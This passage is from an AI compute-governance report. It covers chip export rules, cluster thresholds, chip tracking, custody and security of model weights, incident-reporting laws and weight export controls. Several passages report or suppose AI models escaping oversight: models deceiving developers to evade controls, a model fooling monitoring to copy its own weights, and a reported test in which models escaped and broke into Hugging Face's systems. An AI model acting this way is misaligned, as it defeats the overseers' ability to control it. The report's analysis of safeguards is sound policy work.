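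To get under the density limit, a manufacturer has to spread the performance over more silicon, which costs money. Nvidia did this with the H20, a chip as large as the H100 but with a TPP of only 2,368. Its density was 2.9, just low enough to avoid a second, milder tier of controls as well. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text. To generate one token for one user, the hardware must read Model M's 100 billion active weights, or 200 gigabytes. An H100 reads that much in 60 milliseconds, long enough to do about 300 times the arithmetic the token requires. Serving many users at once uses more of this arithmetic capacity, but TPP still clearly understated what the H20 could do. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or connection speeds.

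### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included memory bandwidth in its next threshold. Since 15 January 2026, it has reviewed some applications to export chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so officials appear to have set the limits to fit these two chips. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well above the limits.

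Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licences for reexports, in-country transfers and sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia, perhaps because BIS wanted every shipment to pass through the United States first.

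The exporter must also certify that it meets a list of conditions. Sales to China must not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from them. The volume sent to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the volume shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured in aggregate TPP since the chip first went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have a limit of zero. The cap protects the American lead in computing power, but it rises with American sales, so it sets no fixed limit on China's computing power.

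An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed, so the exporter's own figures are not the only evidence. Testing in the United States also brings chips made in Taiwan through American customs. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* lists a 25% payment to the government among the rule's conditions, but the rule's text contains no such payment. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the payment as a tariff on H200s that enter the United States on their way to China.

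The remaining conditions concern what happens after delivery. The buyer must screen its customers, and nobody on the main US blacklists or with a military purpose may use the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open-weight model trained on its H200s, because it could not list everyone who might download the model. The chip licence therefore also controls weights, although a breach of that condition would be much harder for BIS to detect than a mislabelled chip.

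### What happened to the sales

Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved nearly 880,000, according to data that a House committee released in November. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the about 950,000 it wanted, while Tencent received permission for all 150,000 it requested. Few chips arrived at first. In July the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

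Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended in October. It then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

Two reports suggest that the conditions were weaker than they looked. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, in The Straits Times, cites a House committee's account that the Commerce Department shared its draft conditions with Nvidia, which then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The newspaper also cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university on the US export blacklist bought H200s in October. If that report is correct, the customer checks failed to stop the kind of sale they were meant to prevent.

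Congress may soon tighten the controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, but none is law yet. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips in the B200's class for at least 18 months. BIS's default is already to refuse those sales, so the act would mainly stop a president from changing that policy quickly.

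### From chips to clusters

The January rule limits the performance of each chip and the total number exported, but not how many chips a buyer may connect in one cluster. If all of Tencent's 150,000 chips were H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, a cluster of all of them could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 days. A rule aimed at large training runs therefore needs a threshold for clusters.

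President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for clusters. It covered those with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second, figures that Ansari also gives. The order did not specify a bit length. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at the dense 16-bit speed, but only 25,000 at the chip's advertised 8-bit speed with sparsity. The owner of 50,000 H100s could therefore have argued that the cluster was above or below the threshold. A threshold in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), such as the 12 million (about 758 H100s) in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, avoids this ambiguity.

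A cluster's speed determines how long a training run takes. The table assumes dense 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, as in the European Commission's example. At 30% utilisation, every run would take two-thirds longer.

| H100s in the cluster | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to train Model M | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 years | 72 years | 400 years |
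| 100 | 10¹⁷ | 234 days | 11.5 years | 64 years |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 23 days | 14 months | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁹ | 2.3 days | 42 days | 234 days |
| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 5.6 hours | 4 days | 23 days |

A cluster at the executive order's threshold could thus perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for models, in a little over three weeks. A cluster a tenth of that size would have needed eight months. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

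### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Three of the treaty proposals compared earlier, those by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, also limit clusters. The table lists their cluster limits, as reported in *How to Catch a GPU*, alongside their training limits. The conversions to H100s use the dense 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | License or monitor clusters above | Prohibit clusters above | License or monitor training above | Prohibit training above |
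|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No figure | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

The comparison lists no cluster limit for a fourth plan, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs. Its ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP is only an example. An expert panel would revise the limits regularly, using capability tests to judge how far to move them.

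The prohibitions differ a thousandfold mainly because the plans would stop AI development at different points. A ban above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimated compute of Grok 4, would leave today's models legal and stop later ones. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and developers had already trained many models above it before it was proposed. Scher and colleagues would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model, which is less than 1% of the compute used in Model M's original training.

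*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on Scher and colleagues' plan and gives the best reason for a low limit. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other states can't verify that it has deleted every copy, and nobody knows in advance how much compute such a model will need, so the limit has to leave a wide margin. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development. A government that thought the danger less severe would consider the margin a large sacrifice.

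The cluster limits partly follow from the training limits. Under Miotti and colleagues' plan, a cluster just below the prohibited size would take 6.3 years to reach the prohibited amount of training, compared with 7.6 months under Aguirre's. Aguirre's larger clusters would need closer supervision because a company could plausibly complete a prohibited training run on a permitted cluster. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, a cluster at the 16-H100 threshold would take four years to reach the prohibited amount of training but only 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training begins.

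A low cluster limit is also much harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, by their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Every licensing or monitoring limit in the table is therefore below the size that satellites can reliably detect. The two prohibitions on clusters are at or above that size, but a state might still be able to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

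### Training across many sites

A cluster threshold assumes that a large training run needs a large cluster. The chips in a run normally exchange results after every step, which requires fast cables and so usually a single site. Distributed training methods let groups of chips work longer between exchanges, so slower connections between sites can be enough. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s contain 1,600 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days if they worked together with no loss of efficiency, or in a month at half that efficiency. No single site would exceed Scher and colleagues' limit. The executive order had the same gap at a larger scale because it defined a cluster as machines in one data center.

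One response is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. In the simplest kind of distributed training, each site holds a complete copy of the model. Common training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights and associated calculations, so Model M would require 38 terabytes, or about 480 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes, enough for a model of about 80 billion parameters. A memory limit would stop an operator from adding memory to a slow cluster to fit a larger model. It would be simple to specify and check but would do little against small, specialised models, and engineers may find better ways of splitting a model between sites.

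Barnett first lists the memory limit, then suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, which would make the rules more intrusive. Internet providers could also look for the traffic that distributed training produces, though Barnett accepts that a competent adversary might disguise it. Agreements could apply the threshold to everyone working on the same run, wherever their chips are, as New York does for developers acting in concert. That would establish who was responsible, but an inspector would still have to discover that the sites were connected.

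### Better chips and better algorithms

Each year, it takes fewer chips to reach a fixed threshold in FLOP/s. Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes about 101,000 H100s but only 44,000 B200s, which fit in a smaller building. A threshold that counts chips has the opposite problem, because the same number of chips can do more work with each generation. Counting in H100-equivalents or aggregate TPP keeps the amount of computation constant, which is probably what lawmakers want, but inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites.

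Algorithmic progress can erode the threshold faster than hardware progress does. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a much wider range than the nine-month halving quoted earlier. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, or four years on 16 H100s. The same cluster would need 54 days three years from now at the slowest rate, or 24 days one year from now at the fastest. Barnett therefore thinks a lasting agreement would also have to restrict some AI research, which governments would find harder to define and verify than a limit on hardware.

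### Checking where the chips are

Rules that rely on owners' reports need a way to check those reports. One approach is to register every chip when it leaves the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three companies make the high-speed memory they use. A register would also work for small clusters, since it would not depend on identifying buildings in satellite images.

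Existing chips are the main difficulty. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI could match 15.7 million to an owner but had located the sites of only 15%. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that on the order of a million chips have no traceable owner. If those chips perform like H100s, 1% of them could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in eight months. Governments could trace more of them through sales records, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, but the number of untracked chips will keep growing until registration begins.

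A register also goes out of date when someone moves a chip, which is the reason for location checks. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that such checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, are the most robust and feasible option. It recommends that one body stay responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. But it also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and says its main value is in producing leads and raising smugglers' costs.

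The chip industry's position on whether tracking is feasible has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. The announcement is strong evidence that the technology exists, though smugglers have not yet tested it on a large scale.

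The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills now attached to the defence bill, would make some form of checking compulsory. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version from March that accepted periodic audits or inventories as well as pings. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

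### Checking what the chips do

Location checks can't show how much training a chip has done or for whom. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest owner because Nvidia designed them to find faults and software can access them. One stronger design would put as many as 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The blocks would count down an allowance of computation, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out unless its owner obtained a new licence. Another design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything entering and leaving the chip.

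Nobody has built a working prototype of either design for this purpose. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme that began now would therefore be ready between 2032 and 2034, and by then algorithms may have made today's cluster thresholds obsolete. Until then, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic at known sites. If inspectors could not rule out a forbidden run, the last resort would be to switch the site off. *How to Catch a GPU* describes this as reliable, but it would be extremely costly for the owner.

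All of these measures concern training. The strictest proposal would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and the compressed copy of Model M needs only 15 to run. Barnett accepts that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and he expects this to be prohibitively difficult. A cluster threshold can delay the creation of such a model, but once the weights exist, it is more practical to apply controls wherever they are stored.

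## Custody of weights: who holds them and what holding them requires

A developer rarely keeps every copy of a model in one place. Alder, the start-up that owns Model M in the earlier example, has no data center, so Birch, a cloud company, stores the weights. Alder might also install a copy at a large customer, lend one to a testing organization or give one to a government. A thief could steal the model from any of these holders, but the main laws on frontier AI put their duties on the developer.

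### Five places to keep a model

| Holder | Who can copy the weights | Who can switch the model off | Who has duties under frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff with access | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud company | The developer, and the host unless encryption prevents it | Either | The developer |
| Customer, on its own premises | The customer, unless special hardware prevents it | The customer; the developer only if the model needs its key | The developer |
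| Outside evaluator given the weights | The evaluator | The evaluator | The developer |
| Government given the weights | The government | The government | The developer |

Custody can be loose even on a developer's own systems. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own machines, though labs increasingly confined them to data centers. Security experts also disagree about how many employees should have access. Some experts interviewed by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, wanted no more than the low tens, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or infeasible.

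A cloud company's administrators control the machines that run the model. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. "Confidential computing" keeps the decrypted weights inside protected hardware, where the machine's operator cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. The protection is still incomplete, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor for part of it and vendors do not claim that their commercial products resist physical attack (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*).

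That gap matters most on a customer's premises, where the customer can open the server. If the software needs a key that Alder renews every week, Alder can stop the model by withholding the key. A customer with an unencrypted copy can run it indefinitely, regardless of the licence terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

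California and New York impose no security duties on someone who only stores a model, because their duties fall on whoever trained it or began training it. California's SB 53, in the copy on the legal research site Counsel Stack, includes risk from the "storage" of a frontier model in its definition of "catastrophic risk", but only storage by the model's developer. Lending weights to an evaluator doesn't count as deploying the model, so it doesn't require a transparency report. New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental organisations, which leaves out government agencies.

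New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) affects hosts indirectly. It requires large developers to publish their practices for securing unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". The wording does not depend on who owns the building where the weights are stored, so those practices should cover copies a developer keeps with a cloud company. But the host is bound only by its contract with the developer. The first version of the act called for protection of models "within the large developer's control", so a developer could have argued that a copy on a customer's premises was outside its control.

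Hosts do have general security duties. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires cloud and data center companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents, whatever data they hold. Neither these rules nor the industry's own standards single out weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists, among the gaps in existing standards, the lack of a definition of weights and checkpoints as critical data. An auditor could therefore approve Birch's data center without checking where Model M is stored.

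### Security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers opportunistic professionals. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 adds most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. A system at level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

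Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At level 2, a company moves all copies of the weights to a limited number of monitored systems. At level 3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and level 5 adds a completely isolated network. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

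RAND's 32 interviewees largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that no company could reach level 5 in 2024.

RAND's scale rates how well a company protects a model but doesn't specify which level each model needs. Companies' own frameworks tie security requirements to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale directly, recommending level 2 for a model that reaches the framework's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI requires stronger security when a model reaches its High capability level, and Anthropic does so at its CB-1 threshold.

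These policies extend to hosts only through the developer. In its October 2024 policy, for instance, Anthropic promised to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment. A cloud company has to follow such a standard only if the developer writes it into their contract, and a small developer may have little power to negotiate with a large host.

### The SL5 standard

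Thiergart and colleagues' standard sets out what level 5 would require. A nonprofit task force published the first draft, dated March 2026, after consulting security staff from the leading labs, government specialists and data center companies. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

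The standard protects "covered models", which are frontier models that pass capability thresholds set by the developer. The developer also decides whether its model has passed them, and its chief security officer or site manager certifies the buildings. The draft lists as an open question whether private certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Covered models are kept on a network that may link several sites but has no connection to the internet. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" contain the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, such as systems for training or inference. Each enclave must be in a single facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, so researchers cannot log in and try something out. Research experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave.

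Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second. The limit should make theft of the weights impractically slow even if an attacker has defeated every other defence undetected. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing legitimate traffic across the boundary, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer.

Enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. To move weights between sites, staff must carry them on encrypted physical media, under guard or with similar physical safeguards. Operations on weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian vetted to the highest of five levels. Before anyone loads the weights at the destination, a cryptographic check can confirm that the chips there are genuine and run authorised firmware.

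This procedure would make it very hard to train one model across several sites. The sites would have to exchange updates by courier, perhaps once a day, and according to the draft, such training may be infeasible. The procedure would also prevent a company from selling access to a covered model over the internet. It is mainly intended for a lab whose AI does much of its research, and which may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it. RAND made a similar exception in 2024, when it recommended complete isolation "except for production use". Nobody has yet shown how to reach level 5 for a model that serves the public.

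### How long a theft would take

The standard lets each organisation set its outbound limit according to the size of the model and the threat. Suppose Alder chooses one megabyte per second. At 8 bits per parameter, Model M's 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes, so sending out a full copy would take about 28 days. Over the 10-gigabit connection in the earlier example, it would take 32 minutes.

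The time depends on what the thief takes:

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Small add-on for a public model | 5 GB | 83 minutes |
| Distilled model | 60 GB | 17 hours |
| Model M at 4 bits per parameter | 1.2 TB | 14 days |
| Model M at 8 bits | 2.4 TB | 28 days |
| Model M at 16 bits | 4.8 TB | 56 days |

Compressing the weights first would require running unauthorised code inside the enclave, which the signing rule is meant to prevent. Stealing half the file from each of two enclaves would also cut the time to 14 days, and no more than half a copy would leave either site. A thief could bypass the limit by carrying out a disk, so the standard also requires at least two authorised people in these areas at all times.

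RAND's interviewees disagreed strongly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful, and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both sides may be right if they had different models in mind. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so a limit of one megabyte per second allows about 22 billion tokens a day, which is plenty for most internal research. But if Model M's customers used a trillion tokens a day, their answers would amount to 4 terabytes daily, more than the whole 8-bit model. A limit high enough for that traffic would be about 46 megabytes per second, and a thief who used all of it could copy the model in about 14 hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method only works if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send.

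The limit also does little to prevent distillation. The Claude exchanges that three Chinese companies allegedly collected, estimated earlier at 32 billion tokens, could leave the enclave in a day and a half.

Even so, the limit gives a developer time to respond. An alarm triggered only by a complete copy would sound on day 28, too late to stop the theft. One set at 1% of the file would sound in under seven hours. Even that would be too late for a five-gigabyte add-on, so the alarm should sound at the first data that the company cannot account for. Software could do this by comparing the volume of data that crosses the boundary with the volume that approved systems recorded sending, although a careful thief might hide the weights inside approved messages.

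A duty to report can start somewhat later than the alarm, because the company needs time to find out what happened. It should not wait for a complete copy, because the report's main use is to warn others, such as another host with the same model or a rival lab facing the same attackers, and they need the warning whether the thief got 5% of the model or all of it. If a leak continued at the full rate, 11% of Model M would have gone after 72 hours, 18% after five days and 54% after 15 days, which are the reporting deadlines in New York, the EU and California respectively. A company that found a leak would normally cut the connection long before any of these deadlines.

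Without a limit on outbound data, someone could steal all the weights within half an hour, too quickly for anyone to act on a measurement of how much had left. For ordinary systems, unauthorised access to the machines or keys that protect the weights is the better trigger.

### Theft as a reporting trigger

Under California's SB 53, accessing weights without authorisation, tampering with them or stealing them is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York started with a broader rule and then adopted California's.

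| Rule | Which thefts count | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Those that give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| RAISE, as amended in 2026 | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 5 days |

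The California deadlines come from JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), also covered the accidental release of weights and their "escape". The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* presented the theft of a dangerous model as a typical case that companies would have to disclose. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

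Suppose that in February a criminal group steals the weights of Model M's successor, which counts as a frontier model in both states. Nobody is hurt until August, when the group uses the model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Under the first RAISE text, a large developer would probably have had to report the theft in February, since the theft of such a model by criminals is fair evidence of increased risk. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the duty to report arises in August at the earliest. It may never arise in practice, because investigators would have to connect the attack to the stolen weights, and the group runs its copy on its own machines.

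The New York act's 24-hour rule applies when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it has injured someone, so a report made under this faster deadline can warn only of further injuries.

Both states have stricter reporting rules for deception by a model than for theft by a person. A developer must report that a model deceived it to get around its controls if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one was hurt. If a model tricked the monitoring system and copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer might well have to tell the state within the normal deadline. If an employee did the same thing for money, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. The employee's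 copy could pose the greater risk, because the buyer presumably plans to use it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to help them comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a plain rule about theft. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, which expressly includes theft of the weights and the model copying itself. The code sets separate deadlines for deaths and serious harm to health, so this duty does not appear to depend on injury. The code applies to models with systemic risk, which Model M is presumed to have.

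New York could return to something like its original rule without another vote by the legislature. The amended act lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Requiring developers to report thefts of unreleased weights seems to fit that power, although a company might argue that it contradicts the legislature's narrower definition.

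### Attempted and partial theft

Most attempts to steal weights should not trigger a report. A well-known AI company may receive fraudulent emails every day, and a regulator would learn little from a notice about each one. A rule would also have to exempt the attempts that companies stage against their own weights at RAND's security level 4.

A failed attempt to steal weights is informative when it gets through a layer of defence. If an intruder obtains a password for the system that stores Model M and a second check stops the login, no weights have left, but one of the company's defences has failed, and other labs may be using the same product. A sensible rule would require a prompt report if an unauthorised person reached the weights or the keys to them, and a periodic summary of attempts that got through at least one layer.

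Theft should be reportable as soon as any weights leave without permission. A regulator does not need to decide whether 40% of a file is "the model" before it receives a warning, and the thief may already have the rest from somewhere else. This rule would produce more reports than one limited to complete copies, but far fewer than the duty, discussed earlier, to report every movement of a part, because authorised transfers would be exempt.

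Early reporting could reveal a company's weaknesses, though New York already reduces this risk by exempting incident reports from its public-records law. A stronger objection is that early reports are often wrong. The first RAISE text addressed this by requiring "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, but that leaves the developer to judge the risk when it knows least about who has the weights. A short initial notice that the company can later correct is a better solution, and the amended act already allows corrections.

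### Should duties follow custody?

If a thief can use any copy, the least secure holder matters most. RAND makes this point about extra copies within one organisation, and it applies equally to copies held by several organisations. Suppose five holders have Model M. Four of them each have a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, and the fifth has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 26%. If the developer, one of the four, became perfectly secure, the figure would fall only to 25%. Reducing the fifth holder's risk to 2% instead would cut it to less than 10%.

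There is good reason for duties to follow custody, so that anyone who holds covered weights must protect them to the same standard. The duty to report would then also fall on the party most likely to notice a theft. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack the week before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. Weights that anyone can download are hardly worth stealing, but an intruder could do a great deal of harm by altering a popular model on such a site. New York will let members of the public, presumably including hosts, report critical safety incidents, but it does not require hosts to report them.

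Developers and hosts can reply that only the developer knows the risks. Alder has tested Model M, while Birch may have only an encrypted file among millions. To find out whether the file was a dangerous model, Birch would have to inspect data that its customers pay it to keep private. The SL5 standard has the same difficulty, because it covers a model only when the developer designates it.

The reply shows that a host cannot classify models, but a host could still guard one, because that requires knowing the level of protection needed, not the results of a virology test. The developer could classify the model and tell every holder what security the model needs, and each holder's duty would begin when it received that notice. European data protection law divides duties in a similar way. A company that processes personal data for another has its own duty to keep the data secure and must tell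 its client about a breach without undue delay. The client then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

Alder would remain responsible for testing Model M and choosing holders that could meet the standard. Birch would have to secure its copy, record who had access and tell Alder promptly about a breach. If Alder failed to give notice, the law should penalise Alder, unless Birch had other good reasons to know what it was storing. Developers would have some incentive to understate a model's danger because secure hosting costs more, so this approach still depends on honest capability tests.

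Requiring the same measures from every holder would go too far. A host that stores an encrypted file without the key can leak only unreadable data, provided the encryption holds, so it needs fewer controls than a host that runs the model. A small evaluator could never afford a level 5 building, so a uniform rule would force it to work inside the developer's enclave. That keeps the weights safer but lets the developer watch and restrict the people who are supposed to be checking it. A government-run facility shared by several evaluators might avoid this problem, but the agency in charge would need its own security duties, which it would not have under New York's definition of a person.

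Custody of the weights also does not cover the techniques that developers use to improve their models, which are the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). These techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A rule about holders works for Model M because its weights are a file, and someone can list every place it is stored. Alder could not make such a list for what its engineers know, and a rival with enough chips might need only that knowledge to train a similar model.

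## Sending weights across borders

Two governments have written export controls specifically for model weights. The United States published its controls in January 2025 and abandoned them before companies had to comply. China proposed its own in October 2026, and so far only the requirement to register exports in advance is in force. The two sets of controls differ on which models they cover and what counts as an export, but both are lenient toward developers that release their weights publicly.

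### The American control

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule created export control category 4E091 for the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An exporter needed a licence to send these weights to any country, unless an exception applied. ArentFox Schiff called the rule's controls on AI models the first ever.

Under the main exception in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a company with its headquarters in the United States or a listed ally could receive weights without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. In return, the data center had to meet security standards, which required it to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet its staff and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If an interface was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, users could reach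 it only through a narrow service, such as one that answers questions. For a file the size of Model M at 8 bits per parameter, that speed is about 150 kilobytes, or roughly 38,000 tokens of text, per second. Unlike California's and New York's laws, the exception therefore gave a security duty to whoever held the copy.

BIS also claimed authority over some models that no American had worked on. A "foreign direct product rule" extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. For 4E091, BIS treated weights as the product of the data center that trained them, so if the chips were subject to US export controls, the weights were too. A French company that trained a covered model in Norway on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

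Published weights were exempt, whoever had trained them, and closed models were exempt if they were trained with fewer operations than the best published model. A single company, even a Chinese one, could therefore have lifted the control from several American models by publishing its model's weights. The second exemption makes sense for general ability, since a foreign buyer could download the stronger model, but it makes less sense for a closed model that scores lower on general benchmarks and is much better at virology.

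The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised them to start preparing, because the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate President Trump's officials. But on 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Some accounts therefore date the rescission to May 2025, but the control on weights stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed it in the same rule that extended chip controls to remote access.

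The control would have applied to very few models at first, since Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only two above the threshold.

### China's draft

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry condemned the American rule on the day it came out, objecting to its controls on model parameters and its reach into other countries' trade, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). The ministry proposed its own control 21 months later.

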